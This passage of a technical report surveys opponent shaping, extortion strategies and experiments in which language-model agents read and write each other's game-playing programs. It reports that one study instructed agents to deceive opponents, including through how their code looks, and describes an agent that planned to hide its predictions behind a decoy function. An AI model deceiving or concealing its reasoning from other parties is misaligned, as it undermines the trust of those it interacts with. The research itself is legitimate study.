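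Kang concludes that looking one move ahead is enough to reach some equilibrium, while sustaining a cooperative one takes longer-term planning. This fits the Prisoner's Dilemma results, since cooperating is never a best response to the next move alone. It doesn't explain the Battle of the Sexes results, because each step of a cooperative pattern in that game is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. An agent that expected its opponent to follow the pattern would follow it too, even if it looked only one move ahead. The agent's 0% score in this game must have another cause, such as failing to predict what it was told in the prompt to expect.

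### Do language models meet the conditions?

Kang cites research suggesting that language models learn from their context in a roughly Bayesian way when the situation is stable. But Kang cites other evidence that the probabilities models state don't match their decisions, so it is doubtful that they choose well given their own beliefs. The sampling procedure compensates by choosing the response for the model. The model got its high scores with this procedure and did much worse when it chose its own moves.

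The most demanding condition is that the list must contain the opponent's real policy. If Bob's agent is also a sampler, its real policy is the whole process of forming beliefs about Alice's agent and responding to them. A list of simple rules, such as "retaliate for three rounds and then forgive", may not include that policy, even if the agent acts exactly like one of the rules for a long time. Kang assumes that the condition holds, whereas reflective oracles were invented to satisfy it. An opponent from another developer might also do something that no policy on the list would do. If every listed policy makes definite predictions, a single move of this kind could rule them all out, and Alice's agent could no longer use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

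The theorem also requires each agent's way of learning to stay fixed for the whole game. Learning in context meets this condition, and so can stored memory if its contents come only from the game. If a developer changes an agent's weights halfway through, its opponent may have spent 200 rounds learning about a policy the agent no longer uses.

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee covers bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection counts as a complete success under the first score. In the second test, the samplers cooperated after the prompt described a cooperative policy and told each agent to expect it from the other. Agents that meet without such a prompt would need another source for this expectation, and they could get it by inspecting each other's policies.

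## Agents that shape each other's learning

If Bob's agent is still learning, it learns partly from the moves that Alice's agent makes. Alice can therefore choose her agent's behaviour partly to influence what Bob's agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. A naive learner, by contrast, improves its policy as if the other agent's policy would stay the same.

### Looking one learning step ahead

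Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method known as LOLA. Suppose that one number, *a*, sets the policy of Alice's agent, and another, *b*, sets the policy of Bob's. Let *A* and *B* be the payoffs that Alice and Bob can expect, which depend on both numbers. If Bob's agent is naive, it changes *b* by

η · ∂*B*/∂*b*,

where η is the size of its learning step. A naive agent on Alice's side would likewise follow ∂*A*/∂*a*. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the payoff it will get after Bob's next step. If the step is small, this payoff is approximately

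*A* + η · ∂*A*/∂*b* · ∂*B*/∂*b*.

To find out how to change *a*, the agent differentiates this expression, which gives

∂*A*/∂*a* + η · ∂*A*/∂*b* · ∂²*B*/∂*a*∂*b*.

The first term is the naive one. The second is the shaping term, which multiplies how much Alice would gain if *b* rose by how much raising *a* would strengthen Bob's incentive to raise *b*. Foerster and colleagues leave out a third term of the full derivative, which adjusts Alice's own incentives for the coming change in Bob's policy. Real policies have many parameters, so the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the formula has the same structure.

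For example, suppose Bob's agent cooperates in a fraction *b* of the rounds of a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice's agent cooperates with probability *a* after Bob's agent cooperates, and never after it defects. Alice's average payoff is 3*b* − *ab* and Bob's is 3*ab* − *b*.

If both agents are naive, Alice's agent always lowers *a*, because rewarding Bob reduces her payoff and she ignores its effect on him. Once *a* is below 1/3, Bob gets more from defecting than from cooperating, so his agent lowers *b*, and both end up defecting. If Alice's agent instead uses LOLA, with *a* and *b* both at ½, the naive term is −½. She would gain 2.5 per unit increase in *b*, and each unit increase in *a* raises Bob's incentive to cooperate by 3, so the shaping term is 7.5η. She therefore becomes more willing to reward cooperation if η is above 1/15.

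Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' policies were consistent with tit-for-tat about 81% of the time. Nobody had programmed them to reciprocate, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the result surprised the researchers.

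LOLA also did better than naive learning against both types of opponent. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent got −1.28 and another naive learner got −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent got −1.04 and a naive learner got −1.54. A more elaborate agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so it gained nothing by looking further ahead.

Alice's agent needs to know Bob's parameters, his payoffs and how his agent learns to calculate the shaping term exactly. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from play. They used a game in which two agents collect coins of two colours, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins regardless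 of colour.

### When both agents expect the other to be naive

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. Each expects to influence the other without having to adapt to the other's influence. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant".

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) shows how trying to shape each other's learning can hurt both players in the "tandem" game. Alice chooses a number *a* and Bob a number *b*, and their payoffs are 2*a* − (*a* + *b*)² and 2*b* − (*a* + *b*)². Each wants their own number to be high, but a high total hurts both. Naive learners settle on a total of 1, where their payoffs add up to 0. A LOLA agent raises its number further because it expects the other player to respond by lowering theirs. When both players use LOLA with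 η = 0.1, the total settles at about 1.31 and their combined payoff falls to −0.82.

A modified method called Stable Opponent Shaping weakens the shaping term where necessary to avoid this. Two agents that use it do better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent can exploit an agent that uses it. Hutter found that choosing between the two methods for the tandem game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If each agent instead expects the other to use LOLA, each is still wrong about the other, because both now look one level further ahead. Willi and colleagues show that if the updates converge as the number of levels grows, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's update is correct given the other's. In some simple games, the updates never converge. COLA trains neural networks to find a pair of consistent updates without working through the levels.

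Willi and colleagues prove that even consistent agents can move away from stable outcomes that naive learners would preserve, although earlier researchers had attributed this to LOLA's mistaken assumption. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA agents achieved nearly the highest possible total payoff, but they didn't learn tit-for-tat.

### Learners that can predict each other's moves

Hutter combined shaping with inspection. Two agents play a one-shot game, update their parameters, and play again, for 1,000 updates. Before each move, an agent can predict how its opponent will act against it. Its policy consists of four probabilities: how often it makes this prediction, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without predicting at all. Each agent must act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time, so that the chain of agents predicting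 each other eventually ends. The policies they can learn include the ε-grounded FairBot.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 40 and the other player got 0. The threshold for cooperating is again one third. Naive learners always ended up defecting, even though they could predict each other. LOLA agents cooperated almost every time if they assumed the opponent's learning step was about three times its real size. When they assumed much smaller steps, they behaved like naive learners, and when they assumed much larger ones, they cooperated less reliably.

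Naive learners didn't keep cooperating even when Hutter started them close to the ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose both agents are close to this policy but sometimes defect by chance. If Alice's agent responds to a predicted defection by defecting, Bob's agent may predict this and defect too. By the one-third rule, Alice's agent does better to cooperate anyway. Naive learners therefore drift towards cooperating whatever they predict, which gives the other agent a reason to defect. The shaping term counteracts this drift because a LOLA agent takes into account that unconditional cooperation would teach its opponent to defect. The LOLA agents stayed near mutual cooperation, but their payoffs kept fluctuating, so they did not fully settle into an equilibrium.

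Hutter's version of Chicken has the same payoffs, except that both players get −30 if they crash. When two naive learners played, one always learned to go straight and the other to swerve, for an average payoff of 20. The table shows the payoffs in both games when a LOLA agent with an assumed step size of 3 played LOLA agents with other assumed step sizes, with the first agent's payoff listed first.

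| Step size the opponent assumes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 29.4, 29.6 | 33.0, 9.8 |
| **3** | 29.8, 29.8 | 21.2, 21.2 |
| **10** | 29.1, 28.7 | 39.4, 1.0 |
| **30** | 29.6, 29.6 | 38.8, 1.2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents do well whatever the opponent assumes, so their owners have little reason to compete over how far ahead they look. In Chicken, the agent that assumes a step size of 3 beats all the others, but if both owners choose that agent, they get about the same as two naive learners would. Shaping in Chicken means getting the opponent to swerve, and only one player can succeed.

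When agents used the approximate version of LOLA with large assumed steps, each went straight because it expected the other to give way, and both got −30. Methods that produce cooperation when players want the same outcome can therefore make matters worse when players have to agree on who gives in.

### Extortion

An agent can also shape a learner without calculating its updates, by following a fixed policy that makes cooperation profitable for the learner but gives the agent most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered such policies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* and called them extortionate.

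In the earlier example, suppose Alice's agent fixes *a* at 0.6, so it cooperates 60% of the time after Bob's agent cooperates and never after it defects. If Bob's agent cooperates in a share *b* of the rounds, Alice gets 2.4*b* on average and Bob gets 0.8*b*, so she always gets three times as much as he does. If Bob's agent is a naive learner, it will keep raising *b*, because that is the only way to increase its own payoff. Once it always cooperates, Alice gets 2.4 and Bob gets 0.8, whereas each would get 2 if both agents always cooperated.

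If *a* is 1, Alice's agent plays tit-for-tat and the players get equal payoffs. As *a* falls towards 1/3, she takes a larger share, but Bob gains less from cooperating, until at 1/3 he gains nothing.

Reading Alice's policy wouldn't help Bob if she can't change it, since cooperating would still be his best response. He could refuse to cooperate, which would lower his payoff by 0.8 and hers by 2.4, but this helps him only if her agent notices and offers better terms. Press and Dyson therefore compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. They argue that Alice should hold firm against an opponent that merely adapts, but be ready to compromise with one that expects her to respond. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that the extortionate policy also earned more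 than a generous one in long experiments where people knew they were playing a computer.

Two fixed extortioners get nothing from each other. If both set the probability at 0.6, neither cooperates after a defection, so cooperation soon ends. But Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortioners can help a population escape from mutual defection. Cooperating raises a player's payoff against an extortioner but not against an unconditional defector, so more cooperative policies can spread. When they excluded extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell, most of all in large populations.

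### From extortion to cooperation

Two extortioners that also adapt may do better. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a shaping agent over many games while its opponents update their policies between games. Because the agent maximises its total payoff over the series, it can learn how its actions affect its opponents' later behaviour without seeing their parameters or learning rules. The method requires some agents to learn quickly and others to learn slowly.

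*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can play both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, through its context, and slowly between games, through changes to its weights. The agents are small recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of the game. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

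During training, each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against simple policies that react only to the previous round. Each simple policy consists of five randomly drawn probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents don't know which kind of opponent they face. In all the main runs, which used ten random seeds, the agents were converging on cooperation.

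Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages to find out why:

1. **Varied opponents teach an agent to adapt.** An agent trained only against the simple policies learned to work out which kind it was facing and switch to a best response during the game.
2. **Other agents can extort an agent that adapts.** The researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to reward cooperation just enough that the frozen agent kept cooperating on unfair terms.
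3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** The researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and each responded during the game. Changes to their weights then reinforced this behaviour, until both were largely cooperating.

Training against a mixture of opponents combines these stages. The simple policies keep the agents adaptable, and the other learners exploit this adaptability.

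Weis and colleagues also tested a more standard learning method, which gave weaker evidence for the third stage. With it, extortioners first moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

It is also unclear what kind of equilibrium this training reaches. For their main method, Weis and colleagues define a "predictive equilibrium", in which each agent's model makes the best predictions it can of the games that the agents' policies produce. They prove that versions of this equilibrium exist under certain conditions, but not that training will reach one or that it will be cooperative. If the models are perfect, a predictive equilibrium corresponds to a subjective embedded equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

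### When information removes the reason to cooperate

Weis and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents received information about their opponent at the start of each game. If the opponent was a simple policy, the agent saw that policy's probability of cooperating in each situation. If the opponent was another learner, the agent saw only a row of zeros, which identified the opponent as a learner. With this information, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

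In the original version, an agent has to adapt to how its opponent plays because it might be facing any of a huge number of policies. It also adapts to learners, so they can influence it by rewarding cooperation. An agent that can see a simple policy's probabilities doesn't need to learn about that policy during the game. The row of zeros also lets the agent treat games against learners as a separate task, so what it learns from simple opponents need not carry over. If neither learner adapts to the other during the game, neither gains by rewarding cooperation, and both do best to defect.

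A second experiment supports this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple policies from training, the agents again ended up defecting. Identifying learners seems to have had a similar effect, because it separated the games against learners from the rest.

This resembles the case of two CUPODs, which cooperate only while their proof searches are too short to predict defection. But it doesn't show that full mutual transparency would destroy cooperation, because the agents could read only the policies of simple opponents, which could not read theirs, and not the policies of other learners. So no agent could learn to act like FairBot and cooperate only with learners whose policies would cooperate with it. A real test would let each learner read or run the other's current policy. Hutter's experiment comes closer to this, and its result depended on how the agents learned, with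 naive learners defecting and LOLA agents cooperating.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can shape another's learning. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its moves affected the opponent's later behaviour. It never saw the opponent's weights. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

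| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players, because the shaper led its opponent to the better of two equilibria. In Chicken, the shaper consistently secured the equilibrium it preferred. The outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies were not equilibria, because the naive learner could have got at least 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, and an average of 0 in matching pennies by choosing at random. A fixed extortioner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent. The shaper did even better by first keeping its opponent cooperative and then gradually cooperating less.

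Giving a naive learner a summary of past play didn't turn it into a shaper, so the longer training horizon seems essential. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, which chose between fixed one-word moves and couldn't negotiate. Their main experiments had only one shaper, so they don't show whether two language models that shape each other would end up cooperating.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on three social dilemmas, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its moves relabelled A and B. The models often cooperated at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in every game. The trained models could also exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily when it used little reasoning.

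LOLA is impractical for models of this size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. The method gives an agent extra credit for actions that benefit the other agent if its own recent advantages have been positive, and for actions that harm the other agent if they have been negative. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

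Models trained this way cooperated with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned higher total payoffs in the other games. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a naive learner against it, the learner couldn't exploit it and moved towards cooperation. Training requires access to the other agents' advantages, which rival developers might not want to share. But a trained model acts only on what it observes in the game, so it can reciprocate without inspecting its opponent's policy.

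## Experiments with language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read an opponent's program before writing their own for a program game. Researchers can therefore use them to test the fourth premise of the argument from inspection to equilibrium, that each agent responds optimally to what it learns. A model may fail to respond optimally because it misreads the opponent's program, or because it reads the program correctly but still chooses a poor response.

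### Predicting what a program will do

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced SPARC, a reading test that contains 239 policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The policies come from a public library and are Python programs of 23 to 278 lines. A model reads one program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program gives the correct answer.

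A model might recognise tit-for-tat from its name, so the test has two harder versions. The masked version removes comments and replaces policy names. The obfuscated version also replaces function and variable names with random strings. The table shows the accuracy of four of the twelve models. The first two reason by default before they answer, and the other two do so only when prompted.

| | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
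|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, answering at once** | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning first** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code, since hiding the names made little difference to their accuracy. Models were less accurate on the 85 programs that make random choices, but some of those errors may be unavoidable. A program that cooperates 90% of the time in each round will cooperate in all ten rounds only about 35% of the time, so even a reader who understood it perfectly could not be sure of the answer.

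All these models are old by late 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect score would not show that a model knows how to respond. The correct answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates, although Alice should cooperate with the first in a long game and defect against the second. To apply the one-third rule, she also needs to know what Bob's program would do if hers defected, and SPARC's questions don't cover this.

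### Models that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents using Kimi-K2, an open model, write programs that played against each other. Each run had ten rounds. In each round, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned the description into a program. The program received the opponent's current code as input and played ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of the Coin Game, a coin-collecting grid game similar to the one used to test LOLA.

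In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player got 5 points for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. In the Coin Game, an agent got 1 point for any coin it took, and its opponent lost 2 if the coin was the opponent's colour.

The agents had one of three instructions:

- **Payoff-maximising.** Get the highest score possible.
- **Cooperative.** Get the highest score possible while cooperating where possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend against exploitation.
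- **Deceptive.** Get the highest score possible, misleading the opponent where this helps, including through how the code looks.

Each pairing had ten runs. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents somewhat, but the losses were moderate, and deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how much each program used its opponent's code, by tracing where that input went. Programs used it most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they mostly responded to past moves. The agents still adapted to their opponents' programs between rounds. A model that compared each program with the opponent's previous one classified only 9.9% as showing no reaction to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

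This shift moved the agents away from reading each other's code, which could have made cooperation an equilibrium. The agents knew that each match lasted ten moves, and a program that reacts only to past moves can't punish a defection on the last one. Two tit-for-tat programs get 30 each, but a program that cooperates nine times and then defects gets 27 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself. A program that reads its opponent's code can punish the final defection in advance, by refusing to cooperate from the start if it finds that the opponent plans to defect at the end.

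In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent read its opponent's program well but wrote a flawed response. It worked out that the opponent followed a fixed rule and that the opponent's only check on other programs was meaningless. It planned to predict the opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide this behind a decoy function, but the finished program has no decoy. The program also counts taking the opponent's coin as worth 2 points, although this changes the difference in scores by 3, and it appears to confuse the two players' coins when predicting the opponent's move.

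In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. Pairs written without coordination cooperated in 85.5% of moves, while two CliqueBots with different text would always defect. But the prompt suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the programs may have cooperated in response to each other's moves rather than because they were similar.

### Reading more and winning less

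In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models repeatedly revised programs that competed against each other in programming tournaments. The programs were normally secret, but in one experiment, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round.

| | Rounds in which it read the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from secret code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
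| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read least gained most. With only three models, this can't show that reading was harmful, but access to the code clearly did not ensure a good response to it. (The main text says that the game was Core War, where programs fight over a computer's memory, while the appendix says it was a different game, Halite.)

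This may be because the models often didn't test their changes. In the main tournaments, for every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that neither the logs nor the model's own tests supported. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in a majority of rounds (56%). An agent that doesn't check whether a new program beats the old one is unlikely to find a best response, even if it understands its opponent's program well.

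### What would show an equilibrium

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that their agents reach "approximate program equilibria". As evidence, they calculated the average payoff of each of the three types against each of the others, then used replicator dynamics to simulate a population. In the Coin Game, every mixed population ended up with only payoff-maximisers. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

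These are equilibria of a game in which the only choices are three instructions. If an all-cooperative population is stable, agents given either of the other two instructions don't earn more in it, but some other program might, such as one that plays tit-for-tat until the last move and then defects. Averaging also hides differences between programs. If one in ten cooperative agents submitted an easily exploited program, the average payoff for cooperative agents could still be good.

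A test for program equilibrium has to start from particular programs, or a particular mixture of them, and look for profitable deviations:

1. Fix Bob's program and record what Alice's program earns against it.
2. Search for a replacement for Alice's program that earns more. The search should allow any program, including one written to exploit a weakness in Bob's code.
3. Run Bob's program again with each candidate, because it may behave differently when it reads different code. If either program randomises, repeat the match enough times to measure the average.
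4. Do the same with the roles reversed.

The largest gain found is a lower bound on how far the programs are from equilibrium. For two tit-for-tat programs in the ten-move game, that distance is at least 2. Finding no gain does not prove that the programs are in equilibrium, because the search may have missed a better program. For some programs, such as a pair of FairBots in the one-shot game, a proof can establish whether they are in equilibrium.

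In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) automate a search of this kind for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the programs written so far, or descriptions of them, and writes a new program to beat a mixture of them. In some versions, the model then revises the new program based on its score.

The new programs played matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 other programs, mostly from old competitions. The most damaging of these opponents beat the programs from the most thorough search by about 25 points on average. The margin was 67 when Gemini wrote each program in one attempt, and 423 for neural networks trained by a standard method. The 43 opponents were not written to beat the new programs, so an opponent designed to do so might win by more.

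### Programmatic iterated best response

Lin and colleagues have a language model write best responses directly. Their method, programmatic iterated best response, takes turns between two agents:

1. Freeze one agent's program and show its code to the model.
2. Have the model write a program for the other agent.
3. Run the new program to find errors, and play it against the frozen one for several games.
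4. Give the model the error messages and the record of play, and let it revise. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
5. Swap the agents' roles and start again.

The method returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff at any stage. It doesn't test whether either agent could gain by deviating.

The experiments used o4-mini. In the first three games, a table set the payoffs, which were the same for both agents. The agents reached the best outcome almost at once in all three, with total payoffs of 6 and 22 in the first two. The fourth was a foraging game on a grid, in which two agents had to collect each piece of food together. Some individual games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. At some steps, the code had errors and could not run. The method returned the programs from step 16.

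In the climbing game, one of the tables, players can score well without playing best responses. Each number below is the payoff that both Alice and Bob receive.

| | Bob picks 1 | Bob picks 2 | Bob picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Alice picks 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Alice picks 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose Bob's first program picks at random. Alice's best response is option 3, which earns her 3.67 on average. Bob's best response to 3 is 2, and Alice's best response to 2 is also 2. Both then stay at 2 and earn 7 each, because either would earn less by switching alone. Lin and colleagues' agents earned 11 each. Either their starting programs already favoured option 1, or the model looked for the best joint outcome instead of responding only to the code it was shown.

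The method is also less closely tied to program equilibrium than Lin and colleagues suggest. The model reads the opponent's code when it writes a program, but the finished program doesn't receive that code as input, so it is a response in the base game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any such program is to defect, so exact best responses would lead to mutual defection. This problem could not show up in the games with shared payoffs.

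### When best responses go round in circles

Letting the finished programs read each other makes cooperation possible, but players who alternate best responses may never settle on a pair of programs. Suppose Alice and Bob play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with this report's usual payoffs and take turns rewriting their programs. When two programs would do equally well, the model chooses a plain cooperator over FairBot because the cooperator is shorter, and FairBot over a plain defector because FairBot might do better later. At first, Alice's program always cooperates and Bob's is FairBot.

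| Who rewrites | Opponent's program | New program | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | Always cooperates | Always defects | −1, 3 |
| **Alice** | Always defects | FairBot | 0, 0 |
| **Bob** | FairBot | Always cooperates | 2, 2 |
| **Alice** | Always cooperates | Always defects | 3, −1 |
| **Bob** | Always defects | FairBot | 0, 0 |
| **Alice** | FairBot | Always cooperates | 2, 2 |

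The programs are now the same as at the start, so the cycle repeats. Every rewrite is a best response to the program it faces, yet each player averages a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If the model kept FairBot when an always-cooperating program would do no better, the players would stop at mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, a different tie-breaking rule wouldn't stop the cycling, because whoever is losing always gains by switching.

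Responding to a mixture of earlier programs can stop the cycle. Against an equal mixture of the three programs in the table, FairBot earns 4/3 on average, while always cooperating and always defecting each earn 1. The model would therefore write FairBot without a rule for ties. Hennes and colleagues also respond to mixtures, but they weight the earlier programs by calculating an equilibrium among them.

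### Newer models and strategies written in prose

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* tests more recent models on strategies written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the amount received, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Sharing is worthwhile if it raises another player's probability of sharing in return by more than about 0.2.

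Nine strategies played every possible pairing, for 81 decisions in total. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus 4.6 on 78. The models therefore read the strategies consistently, but not necessarily correctly, since strategies written in prose can't be run like code to check the answer.

The most successful strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule allows either both to share or both to take, and the models chose to share. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but Mirror's text doesn't require two copies to share, and another model might choose to take.

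As in the program game, reading each other's strategies did not remove the bad equilibrium, in which everyone always takes. Some conditional cooperators also failed to cooperate with each other. One strategy refuses to share with players who are generous to takers, and another refuses to share with anyone who takes from the unconditionally generous, so the two take from each other even though both generally reward cooperation.

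As with programs, the ranking also depends on which strategies take part. The models only applied strategies they were given, so the results don't show whether they would choose the best strategy themselves.

### Contracts, mediation and repetition

Inspection is one of several ways to make cooperation rational. Tewolde and colleagues compared four others on the same models and games. Six language-model agents, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, made over 50,000 decisions in total. The table gives average scores over four social dilemmas, where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the score after replicator dynamics had made the more successful models more common.

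| | What it adds to the game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, with partners' histories** | New partners, with records that trace back through earlier partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, own history only** | New partners, with a record of each one's recent games | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
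| **Mediation** | A third party that can act for the players | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | Enforceable payments that depend on actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation, though reputation may need the longer records. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the base game, then mediation and contracts can each support that outcome in equilibrium, as can repetition and reputation when the chance of another round is high enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used each mechanism.

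In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a 2026 blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that models do better when they can easily see how a mechanism changes their choice. For example, a contract in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. If Bob cooperates, Alice then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. She should therefore cooperate whatever she expects Bob to do.

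A mediator can make the choice almost as easy. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for Alice than acting for herself. By contrast, her best choice in a repeated game or a program game depends on which policy she expects Bob to use.

Mediation also relies on a limited form of inspection. The players know the mediator's whole plan in advance but don't have to read each other's policies. The mediator looks only at who has delegated, which avoids the circularity of policies predicting each other. But the players have to trust a third party with their moves. Contracts need someone to enforce payments, and repetition needs a continuing relationship.

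Tewolde and colleagues did not test inspection, so its place in this ranking is still unknown. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* proposes adding published strategies to their benchmark. Tewolde cautions that the current scores are for particular implementations, and that a different way of agreeing on a contract or presenting a reputation could change the ranking.

Language models sometimes cooperate without inspecting each other's policies. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents sharing a network, or acting as firms that choose how much to produce, tended to cooperate over several rounds instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code therefore does not by itself show that reading the code caused it. A fair comparison would run the same agents with and without access to each other's policies.

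### Agents in real use

All these experiments took place in artificial games, and none involved deployed agents inspecting each other's policies. They show that language models can use access to each other's policies when a researcher provides it, but they don't show that companies provide this access or that agents seek it out.

Companies often have reasons not to let others read their agents' programs. Yang and colleagues kept programs secret in their main tournaments because competitors outside the laboratory can usually keep theirs secret too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents outside a controlled experiment may have less information than agents that read each other's source code.
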